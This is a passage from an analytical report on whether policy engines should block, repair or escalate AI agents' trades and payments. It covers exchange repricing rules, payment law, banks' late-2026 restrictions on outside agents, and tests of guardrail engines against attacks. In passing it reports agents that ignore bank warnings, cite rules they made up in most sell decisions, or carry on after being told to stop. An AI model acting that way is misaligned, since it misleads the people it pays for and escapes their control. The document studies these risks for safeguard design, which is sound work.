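By contrast, an investment manager whose client has already delegated the choice of funds and amounts can correct a draft portfolio under that mandate, subject to its limits and the manager's duties to the client. If the customer runs the engine, the customer's own software changes the order before it reaches the broker, who receives an order for 1,000 shares and exercises no discretion.

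### Exchanges that change the price

Exchanges do repair orders routinely. In the US, one exchange generally shouldn't display an offer to buy a share at the same price at which another exchange displays an offer to sell it. Other rules restrict short sales in a share that has fallen at least 10% from the previous day's close, and keep trades within a price band that moves with the market. Exchanges could reject every order that conflicts with these rules, but many of them move the price instead. With a minimum price step of one cent, the changes look like this:

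| Order | Obstacle | Price after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Buy at 10.05 or less, on this exchange only | Another exchange has shares for sale at 10.05 | 10.04 |
| Sell short at 10.00 or more | The best bid is 10.00, and short sales must be above it | 10.01 |
| Buy at 10.60 or less | The top of the price band is 10.50 | 10.50 |

All three changes stay within what the customer authorised. A limit price is the worst price the customer will accept, so a buyer who agreed to pay up to 10.05 has also agreed to pay 10.04. The number of shares doesn't change. The customer risks missing the trade but can't get a worse price than the limit.

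A customer who doesn't want that risk can often choose to have the order cancelled instead. On EDGX, a US exchange run by Cboe, the Cancel Back instruction makes the system return an order that it can't display or execute at the order's limit price. This may suit a trading program because the program can then decide whether to bid 10.04.

The number of shares is harder to classify. An ordinary order can fill in part, so an investor who asks for 1,200 shares already accepts that they may get only 1,000. This gives some support to clamping. But after a partial fill, the remaining 200 shares usually stay on order, whereas a clamp drops them.

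The SEC's January 2015 case against EDGA and EDGX, two exchanges formerly owned by Direct Edge, shows what can go wrong when an exchange's rules don't properly describe how it corrects orders. The rules described a single process for repricing orders, but the exchanges offered three versions. The rules didn't fully explain the prices at which the exchanges would rank and execute repriced orders, or which version took priority. The exchanges had given details to only some members, including high-frequency trading firms that had helped shape how the orders worked. The exchanges paid a $14 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

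The SEC objected to the difference between how the exchange repriced orders and how its filed rules described it, not to repricing itself. Exchanges have to file their rules with the SEC and follow them. A company that runs a policy engine has no such duty, so the case is only an analogy, though a close one. A customer who reads in an engine's documentation that it "adjusts orders above the limit" can't tell whether it will reduce an order to the limit, split it or buy something else. If only a few customers are told the details, they can plan around them, which is unfair to the others.

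### Payments in the wrong amount

For wire transfers, US law treats a changed amount as an error by the bank. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which the states have adopted and which mainly covers payments between businesses, requires a bank that accepts a payment order to carry it out as instructed. Under section 4A-302, the bank may not even deduct its own fee from the amount it sends unless the customer has told it to. Section 4A-303 sets out what happens when the bank gets it wrong. Suppose a company orders a payment of 12,000 dollars:

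| What the bank sends | What the company owes the bank |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000, then another 2,000 to correct the error | 12,000 |
| 15,000 | 12,000 |
| 12,000 twice | 12,000 |
| 12,000 to the wrong payee | Nothing |

If the bank sends too much, it has to try to recover the excess from whoever received it. If it sends too little, it can collect only what it sent from the company, unless it sends the rest. A payment that the bank clamps to a limit therefore counts as unfinished. Between the company and its bank, the proper remedy is a second payment for the difference, even though that would defeat a finance director's limit. A bank that doubts an order can more simply reject it, which it can usually do unless it has agreed to accept it.

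If a company's own policy engine cuts a 12,000-dollar payment to 10,000 before the bank receives the order, the bank makes no mistake by sending 10,000. If the order carries the company's credentials and passes an agreed security check, the company will probably be bound by it, even if nobody at the company wanted that amount. The company still owes the supplier the remaining 2,000.

Under Article 64 of the EU's Second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it in the form agreed with the payment provider. The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 contain the same rule. If the payer didn't consent, the provider generally has to refund the payment by the end of the next business day.

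Under the EU's technical standards, a payer's approval of an electronic payment with a code or a banking app must be tied to one amount and one payee, and changing either invalidates it. A payment provider that cut a payment from 12,000 euros to 10,000 after such an approval would need a new one. The UK kept this requirement when it left the EU. Some payments, including certain small ones and some made through secure corporate systems, are exempt from this authentication but still need consent. In November 2025, the EU institutions provisionally agreed on a regulation to replace much of the directive, which will apply after a transition period.

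A payer can consent to a range of amounts. In the UK, a customer can set up a variable recurring payment with a maximum for each payment and for each month. If a company's mandate allows any amount up to 10,000 pounds and a policy engine reduces a payment from 12,000 to 10,000, the mandate covers the reduced payment. The payer has therefore probably consented in law, even if they did not want to make a partial payment.

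The directive also requires a provider that refuses a payment to tell the customer, give the reasons if possible, and explain how to correct any factual mistake that led to the refusal, unless another law forbids disclosure, as it may in a money-laundering case. This is close to a block with feedback, and it leaves the customer to make the correction and submit a new instruction.

A payment system can avoid disputes over amounts by not letting the agent set them. GoCardless, a company that collects bank payments for businesses, did this in what it calls the UK's first agent-run payment between bank accounts, a donation to the charity Trussell. GoCardless' *What we learned building the UK’s first agentic bank payment* (2026) explains that the amount is fixed before the conversation with the agent begins. The payer then confirms their details in a secure form that the agent can't read, and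 approves one-off payments in their banking app. GoCardless's systems report the outcome, so the process doesn't rely on the agent's account of it. A policy engine has nothing to correct after the payer agrees. The method suits a donation or a fixed price better than a supplier's invoice, where the agent has to find out what the company owes.

### Payee names that nearly match

Banks choose not to correct some payment details, even though they easily could. Since October 2025, payment providers in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the name on the account before the payer authorises a credit transfer. If a company enters "Acme Tools GmbH" and the account belongs to "Acme Tooling GmbH", the provider shows the company the correct name and lets it decide whether to authorise the payment, although the provider could fill in the name itself. UK banks handle close matches the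 same way under the Confirmation of Payee scheme.

Changing the payee's name wouldn't change where the money goes, because the account number determines that. A mismatch between the name and the account usually means that somebody abbreviated a company's name, but it can also mean that a fraudster has opened an account under a similar one. Silently correcting the name would remove this evidence of possible fraud, just as clamping an oversized payment to the limit hides that it was too large.

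These rules assume that a person reads the result. An agent making the payment may receive the message "close match: Acme Tooling GmbH" and continue without telling anyone. The correction is then automatic again, even though the bank has reported the mismatch. The rules don't clearly settle whether an agent's acceptance counts as the payer's decision, though a company that has authorised its agent to pay will find it hard to argue that it doesn't. An engine could escalate any result except an exact match.

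Another gap is that businesses in the EU can opt out of the name check when they submit many payments as one package. A company that opted out years ago for its payroll may forget that the opt-out also applies when it lets an agent pay suppliers in batches.

### What the banks decided in October and November 2026

Meta launched a personal assistant called Muse in September 2026, and within weeks several US banks had restricted outside agents. The National Law Review (2026) describes what four of these banks decided. The last column includes later changes.

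| Institution | Date | Outside agents | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 13 October | May not act inside customer accounts | A customer who lets an agent in authorises everything it does, under terms effective 1 January 2027 |
| Charles Schwab | 16 October | Blocked when they try to move money | No new terms reported |
| Citigroup | 16 October | May not log in or make transactions | The customer, under terms updated in November |
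| Wells Fargo | Terms effective 24 November | Allowed, but the bank may restrict them | The customer |

The first three chose a hard block on the whole channel. A bank can't distinguish an agent that logs in with a customer's password from the customer, so it can't set separate limits for the agent or keep a separate record of its actions. Checking each of the agent's payments against rules for agents would require a different connection. Schwab is developing one that lets agents see information but not move money. PNC's terms, which take effect in December, prohibit transactions by outside agents unless the bank specifically permits them, according to EURweb's *Major Banks Warn About AI Access to Customer Accounts*.

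The scale of the problem is unclear. The National Law Review reports that Schwab blocks such attempts 10 to 20 times a week, while PYMNTS, a payments news site, says "dozens of times". IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* notes that reports in October didn't establish widespread unauthorised transfers or losses. The banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out, because an agent could move idle cash to an account that pays more interest. The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026) cites an estimate that paying 3% on such deposits would cost JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo $47 billion a year.

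PYMNTS, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that in November JPMorgan was blocking agents that shopped with a customer's card number, while agents were already using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup.

### Whether the terms cover a corrected payment

Wells Fargo's new terms go furthest in treating the agent's acts as the customer's. The bank explains in *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) that requests sent through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". According to Realtid's *Bankerna*, a Swedish news report on the changes, the customer is responsible even when the agent exceeds its mandate, and the bank doesn't review the transactions. Citigroup's terms make customers bear the loss if somebody hacks the tool.

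The idea of treating unintended transactions as authorised is older than AI agents. The version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) that took effect in May already covered people whom a customer authorises to use an account. It treats all their transactions as authorised, including ones "you did not want or intend", unless the law prohibits this.

The published terms and summaries don't mention an engine that changes a payment before it reaches the bank. Suppose a customer asks an agent to pay a $1,200 bill, and an engine reduces the payment to $1,000. The analysis below is inference from their wording, and no court has tested it.

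If the customer or the agent's developer runs the engine, the terms probably cover the corrected payment. The bank receives a request for 1,000 dollars through the tool and can't tell that the agent first proposed 1,200. An engine from a third company, placed between the agent and the bank, would probably also count as part of the tool, since Wells Fargo defines an agent broadly. Proving that the engine changed the amount wouldn't help the customer much against the bank, because the terms already cover acts the customer never wanted. The customer might have a claim against the company that supplied the engine, depending on their contract.

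The result is likely to differ if the bank runs the engine, because the bank then receives an instruction for 1,200 dollars and sends 1,000. If a term treats the agent's instruction as the customer's own, the customer has told the bank to pay 1,200 dollars. The US Electronic Fund Transfer Act makes a bank liable for a consumer's losses if it fails to transfer the correct amount when the consumer has properly instructed it. That duty depends on the terms of the account, so a bank could try to add a term that lets it reduce payments.

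The banks' terms also can't take away the rights the act grants consumers. For unauthorised transfers, those rights include caps on the customer's loss, typically 50 dollars for a debit card reported missing within two business days. Mondaq's *The Next AI Frontier* puts the usual upper cap for debit cards at 500 dollars. But under Regulation E, which implements the act, a transfer generally isn't unauthorised if the customer gave the person who made it the means of access, even if that person exceeded their authority. This applies until the customer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission.

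This exception may not cover software. Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and an agent is neither. A bank could argue that the company behind the agent is the person, or that the customer made the transfer using the agent as a tool. A customer could argue that they authorised only a payment of 1,200 dollars to one payee. The Paypers reports that US officials think the law on how customers authorise such systems may need clarifying.

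Wells Fargo's customers have to revoke an agent's permission in time, keep proof and show it on request, and they remain responsible for its payments until they have told the bank. Switching the agent off in a policy engine would stop its payments only if the engine controls every route to the account, and it wouldn't notify the bank. If the agent still had the password and kept paying, the customer would probably be liable for those payments too. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer quoted by Realtid, asks what happens when a customer can prove that they ordered an agent to stop and it carried on.

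Bank of America wants a person to authorise money leaving an account while the bank and agent providers work out who should be liable. In September it joined five other banks in publishing principles for purchases by agents. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) reports that the six banks consider it unclear who is currently liable and complain that disputes don't involve all the relevant parties. A company that runs a policy engine could easily be one of the missing parties, although its log may hold the only record of what the agent proposed before the engine changed it.

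## Choosing between a block and a repair

SAE, the crypto-trading engine, can allow an order, reduce it to fit the engine's limits, or block it. Borjigin and colleagues tested SAE by replaying three months of market data with and without the engine. Their results favour repairing orders over blocking them, partly because of the metrics they chose.

### What the SAE replay measured

The data covers Bitcoin and Ether perpetual futures, contracts that track a coin's price and never expire, in 15-minute steps from 1 September to 1 December 2025. Borjigin and colleagues mixed a strategy's ordinary orders with attacks, such as requests for too much leverage or floods of orders. They compared five setups:

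| Setup | Maximum drawdown | Attacks that succeeded | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No engine | 46.4% | 100% | 0% |
| Fixed limits | 11.8% | 88.5% | 1.1% |
| Budgets | 3.3% | 76.0% | 0% |
| Budgets and pauses | 3.6% | 75.9% | 0% |
| Full SAE | 3.2% | 72.8% | 0% |

Maximum drawdown is the account's largest fall from a peak. The fixed limits, which are ordinary risk controls such as a leverage cap and a stop-loss, produced 80% of the total reduction in drawdown. Budgets that tighten with market conditions produced most of the rest. The full version, which also factors in how far to trust the agent's software, added little.

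Nearly three-quarters of the attacks still got through the full version. Borjigin and colleagues say they set the engine to avoid false blocks, so it limited ambiguous requests more often than it blocked them. Their tuning procedure also accepted any settings that let through up to 80% of attacks, then chose among them mainly by losses. The attack success rate may therefore reflect that 80% target more than what the engine could achieve.

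The engine mostly made bad trades smaller. Actions outside the intended policy fell only from 5.9% to 4.7% of the total, but their estimated share of losses fell from 65% to 2%. That is a good result for a trading account, but it would be a poor one for payments, because making a payment to a thief smaller doesn't prevent the theft.

### What the scores leave out

These results count only outright refusals as false blocks. Borjigin and colleagues mention a stricter definition that also counts "overly constrained" orders, but report no results for it.

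Suppose an agent places ten sound orders of 1,000 dollars each. An engine that refuses one and passes the rest has a false-block rate of 10% and executes 9,000 dollars of orders. An engine that cuts every order to 8% of its size, as SAE did in the earlier leverage example, has a false-block rate of zero but executes only 800 dollars. Anyone comparing blocks with repairs should therefore also report how much of the requested value each engine executed.

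Smaller orders also tend to reduce drawdown. The strategy lost an average of about 0.007% per step without SAE and about 0.002% with it, and a losing strategy loses less if it trades less. A fairer test would also include an engine that cuts every order by the same factor, chosen to match SAE's average exposure. If SAE still had the smaller drawdown, some of the reduction would be due to its choice of which orders to cut.

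The figures are also hard to reconcile. SAE's average loss per step would add up to between 14% and 18% over all 8,736 steps in the window, which is impossible if the account never fell more than 3.2% from a peak. The results may come from a shorter test period within the window.

The replay covers only two coins and one quarter, in a simplified simulator. Its authors also have a commercial interest in the result, since three of the five work for True Trading, an AI-based crypto exchange. One of the three, Ben Bilski, launched the exchange in 2025, according to Kirui (2025), in *NAGA Founder Ben Bilski Launches “AI-Native” Decentralized Exchange on Solana*. His company had raised 10 million dollars and was selling a token for use on its trading platform, according to Finance Magnates' *Former NAGA CEO Leads $10M True Labs Seed for AI Crypto Trading*.

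### Limits in two working fleets

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes agents in daily use on two systems, both run by the researchers' employer, DXRG. In the first, 3,505 agents traded cryptocurrencies with customers' real money for 21 days in February and March 2026. In the second, several hundred agents traded perpetual futures from June to August, mostly in simulated accounts of 10,000 dollars.

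In the first system, described in *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), software outside the model blocked any trade that exceeded a maximum size or a limit on how far the price could slip. The paper reports that 99.9% of submitted transactions settled. That figure excludes the blocked trades, so it doesn't show how much legitimate trading the limits prevented.

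In the second system, customers set their risk appetite with a slider, and each step up added about 0.4 to the agent's leverage. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six groups by volatility and found that median leverage was 5 in every group, although the most volatile group was nearly six times as volatile as the calmest. The exchange's simulated liquidation rule closed 0.7% of positions in the calmest group and 4.3% in the most volatile.

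Asking the agents to be careful didn't change this. The prompt told them to state how far the price could move before liquidation. They did so in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, but still chose the same position sizes as before. Positions for which they stated the distance were liquidated more often (5.8% compared with 1.2%). Barton and colleagues think agents stated it mainly when they were already planning an aggressive trade.

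They propose that the trading tool lower leverage as volatility rises, which would be a clamp with a moving limit. If the tool kept leverage times volatility at the least volatile group's level, it would cut a requested leverage of 5 to about 0.9 in the most volatile group.

Barton and colleagues compared 16 exit rules on the same positions, presumably by recalculating results from recorded prices. The clearest benefit came from a fixed pair of orders that closed a position at a 2% loss or a 4% gain. This improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points per position, and about 60% of the improvement came from avoiding liquidations. None of the rules made the fleet profitable. Limits can reduce the loss from a bad trade, but they don't improve the agent's choice of trades.

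Adding protection can also fail. During one 48-hour period, a quota error left 24 of 35 new positions without their protective exit orders. Submitting the entry and exit together as a single order, as suggested earlier for stop-losses, would prevent this.

These figures probably make the second fleet look better than it was, because its paper accounts paid no funding charges, always traded at the quoted price and faced liquidation later than they would have on the real exchange. Neither fleet's results directly compare blocks with repairs.

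### Useful work within a risk budget

A company needs some way to weigh finished work against violations. Kaptein and colleagues state the goal for a whole fleet of agents:

maximise E[Σu] subject to E[Σv] ≤ B

Here u is the value of a task, v is the probability that it ends in a violation, E is expected value, and B is the company's risk budget. An engine that blocks everything meets the constraint but fails the objective.

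Suppose a company has 1,000 tasks worth 50 euros each. For 900 of them, the chance of a violation is 0.1%, and for the other 100 it is 10%. If the engine lets them all run, the company can expect 10.9 violations. With a budget of 5 expected violations, the engine has to stop at least 59 of the risky tasks, which costs 2,950 euros in lost work. Sending those 59 to a person would save most of that value, provided that the reviews are accurate and cost less than 50 euros each.

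The probabilities are hard to get. Kaptein and colleagues' engine uses scores that indicate how serious a concern is, and nobody has checked them against actual violation rates. Their formula also combines the rules as if they were independent. If 20 rules each give an action a 3% chance of violation, the combined score is 46%, and the engine might block the action even though the risk under each rule is small.

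The objective has a larger gap for repairs. A corrected action that follows every rule counts as no violation, and u is never negative, so a harmful repair scores no worse than a block. In the earlier example of the misread yen invoice, cutting the payment to the limit cost the company 40,000 dollars, but the objective would not include that loss. To compare a repair with a block, a company also has to assign a cost to mistakes that break no rules.

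### A rule for a single action

The following rule does that. It is our own working, and nobody has tested it on a live engine. It needs four numbers:

- q is the probability that the request was sound apart from its excess.
- M is the cost of missing a sound action because the engine blocked it.
- R is the cost of getting only the reduced version of a sound action.
- H is the harm if the engine corrects and executes an action that was wrong to begin with.

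We assume that blocking a wrong action costs nothing. A block then has an expected cost of qM, and a repair costs qR + (1 − q)H. The repair is cheaper when:

q(M − R) > (1 − q)H

If M is greater than R, this is the same as q > H / (H + M − R).

A clamp cuts the order for 1,200 shares at 50 euros each to 1,000 shares. Suppose that, if the order was sound, blocking it would cost the investor 200 euros, while the clamp would cost 50, including the trouble of buying the remaining shares. If the order was a mistake, the clamp leaves the account with 50,000 euros' worth of unwanted shares. Someone who notices within minutes might sell them for 50 euros in trading costs. If nobody notices until the price has fallen by 6%, the loss is 3,000 euros.

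If H is 50 euros, the engine should repair the order when q exceeds 0.25, but if H is 3,000 euros, q has to exceed 0.95. The same clamp can therefore be sensible in an account that somebody watches but too risky in one that nobody checks until the next day.

When R is at least as large as M, no value of q justifies a repair. This is roughly true of the 12,000-euro invoice, where a partial payment is hardly better than none.

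M also depends on what happens after the block. If the agent receives a useful reason and submits a correct order a minute later, the investor loses only a little time. If that lowers M from 200 euros to 60, the threshold with H at 50 rises from 0.25 to 0.83. Good feedback therefore weakens the case for repair, but it can also add steps. In tests with *AgentLTL* (2026), a system that checks the order of an agent's steps, blocking with a warning added about six tool calls for one model and ten for another.

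### When to ask a person

A third option is to ask the user. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, an early Microsoft assistant that read emails and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted an appointment and weighed the harm of acting wrongly against the harm of failing to act. Depending on the result, it acted, asked the user or did nothing. *CATWAY* (2026) applies a similar calculation to robots that can carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse it.

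Suppose asking about our share order costs 60 euros in staff time and delay, and the reviewer always decides correctly. With H at 3,000, the cheapest response is to block if q is below 0.3, repair if it is above 0.997, and ask in between. With H at 50, a repair costs 50 euros whether or not the order was sound, so asking is never worthwhile. Asking is less valuable if the reviewer is inattentive, because some wrong orders will go through at full size.

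A repair with a low expected loss can still carry a small risk of a ruinous one. If a repair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 40,000 euros, its expected loss is only 40 euros, which may look acceptable compared with the cost of a block. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) adds a second condition to limit this risk. An agent may proceed only if the expected loss is no greater than the cost of holding back and the probability of a loss above a set size stays under a limit. A company that accepts at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing more than 1,000 euros would block this repair.

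q is the hardest number to estimate. A company can start by having people review past violations. If 196 of 200 slightly oversized orders turn out to have been sound, the estimate is 0.98, but with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be as low as the threshold of 0.95, so the company can't be confident that q exceeds it. Past orders are also a poor guide during an attack, because an attacker who knows which violations the engine repairs can imitate them.

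### Six questions before a repair

Most companies won't have reliable figures for all four numbers. They can still ask what would make a repair cheap or dangerous:

1. Would a smaller or altered version still be useful? If not, R is as large as M.
2. Can someone undo it? A payment that the company can't recover makes H large.
3. Does the change only reduce exposure? Buying more of something else creates a new way to lose money.
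4. Does the engine know the cause of the violation? Without the cause, q is a guess.
5. Did someone with authority over the money agree to this kind of change? If not, the engine should ask, even if the repair looks cheap.
6. Will the agent learn what changed? Otherwise it may repeat or "complete" the action.

LookOut illustrates the third question. When it couldn't work out the time of a meeting, it opened the right week in the calendar and left the rest to the user. Horvitz calls this "doing less" but doing it correctly. Setting money aside in cash is similar because the customer can still decide how to invest it.

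An agent's own explanation is weak evidence for the fourth question. Barton and colleagues found that 57% of decisions to sell in tests before the first DXRG fleet went live cited rules that the agent had made up. Changes to the prompt reduced this to 3%. The type of violation can be more informative. Sankar and colleagues found that 268 of the 1,702 calls that LeanGuard stopped in customer-service tests concerned something that didn't belong to the customer, such as another person's order. Changing the amount would not fix such a call.

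Altering an agent's tool call can derail the rest of its task. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) studies software that accidentally changes calls before they reach the tool. Undoing the change fixed 137 of the 173 failures that involved a changed call. One version of the paper's system also reports the call both as sent and as received, which would suit a policy engine that corrects calls deliberately.

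The position of the notice may matter as well. In the DXRG tests, a sentence about trading fees appeared in 3% of the agents' reasoning when it was in the prompt's eighth paragraph, and in 74% when it was in the first. It therefore seems sensible to put a correction at the start of the tool's reply.

### Four cases

The table applies the first five questions to four common violations. The sixth has the same answer in every case, because an engine that can't report a change shouldn't make it.

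| | Unapproved payee | Oversized share order | Draft portfolio over a cap | Sale that closes a position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still useful after the change? | Only if the new payee is right | Usually | Usually | Yes |
| Can someone undo it? | Often not | At a cost | At a cost, perhaps with tax | By buying back at a new price |
| Only reduces exposure? | No | Yes, unless it is part of a hedge | Only if the excess goes to cash | Yes, up to the number of shares held |
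| Cause known? | No | More likely if the excess is small | Often | Often |
| Change authorised? | Rarely | If the customer agreed in advance | If the customer approves the result | If the customer agreed in advance |
| Response | Block and ask | Cut small excesses, ask about large ones | Move the excess to cash, then ask for approval | Cut it or exempt it from the limit |

Suppose the agent proposes to send 9,000 euros to "Acme Tooling", but the supplier list contains only "Acme Tools". If the agent just got the name wrong, substituting the approved supplier fixes the payment and R is zero. If the company owes Acme Tools nothing, it could lose the full 9,000 euros. If blocking the payment would cost 200 euros in delay, the probability that the agent meant Acme Tools would have to be about 98% to justify the substitution, and a similar name isn't enough to establish that.

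The order for 1,200 shares is 20% over its limit. The customer's past orders determine whether that is a small error. If the customer usually buys about 1,000 shares, the request is probably sound. If they usually buy 12, the agent may have misplaced the decimal point, and reducing the order to the 1,000-share limit would leave it almost as wrong as before.

For the draft portfolio of 60%, 30% and 10%, which repair the engine uses matters more than whether it repairs or blocks. Moving the 15% above the cap into cash passes the third question, but projection fails it because it buys more of the other two funds. The customer hasn't approved the draft yet, so the engine can easily show them the corrected version. If an account already holds too much of a fund, a sale may trigger tax that nobody can reverse, so the engine should ask the customer before selling unless they have agreed to automatic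 sales.

Blocking a sale that closes a position leaves the money at risk, so a repair is the more cautious choice here, unlike in most cases. Suppose an account holds 1,800 shares at 50 euros, the agent wants to sell them all, and the limit is 1,000 per order. If the price falls by 2 euros while the sale waits, a block costs the investor 3,600 euros. A clamp, which reduces the order to 1,000 shares, costs 1,600 euros because only 800 shares remain unsold. If the sale was a mistake, buying back the 1,000 shares might cost 100 euros. The engine should therefore clamp the order even if there is only a 5% chance that the agent was right to sell.

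Exempting such sales from the order limit would be better still, as long as the engine first checks how many shares the account holds. An agent that sells 2,000 shares when it holds 1,800 closes its position and opens a short position of 200 shares. The right repair is to cut the order to 1,800. The engine should also check that the shares aren't part of a hedge.
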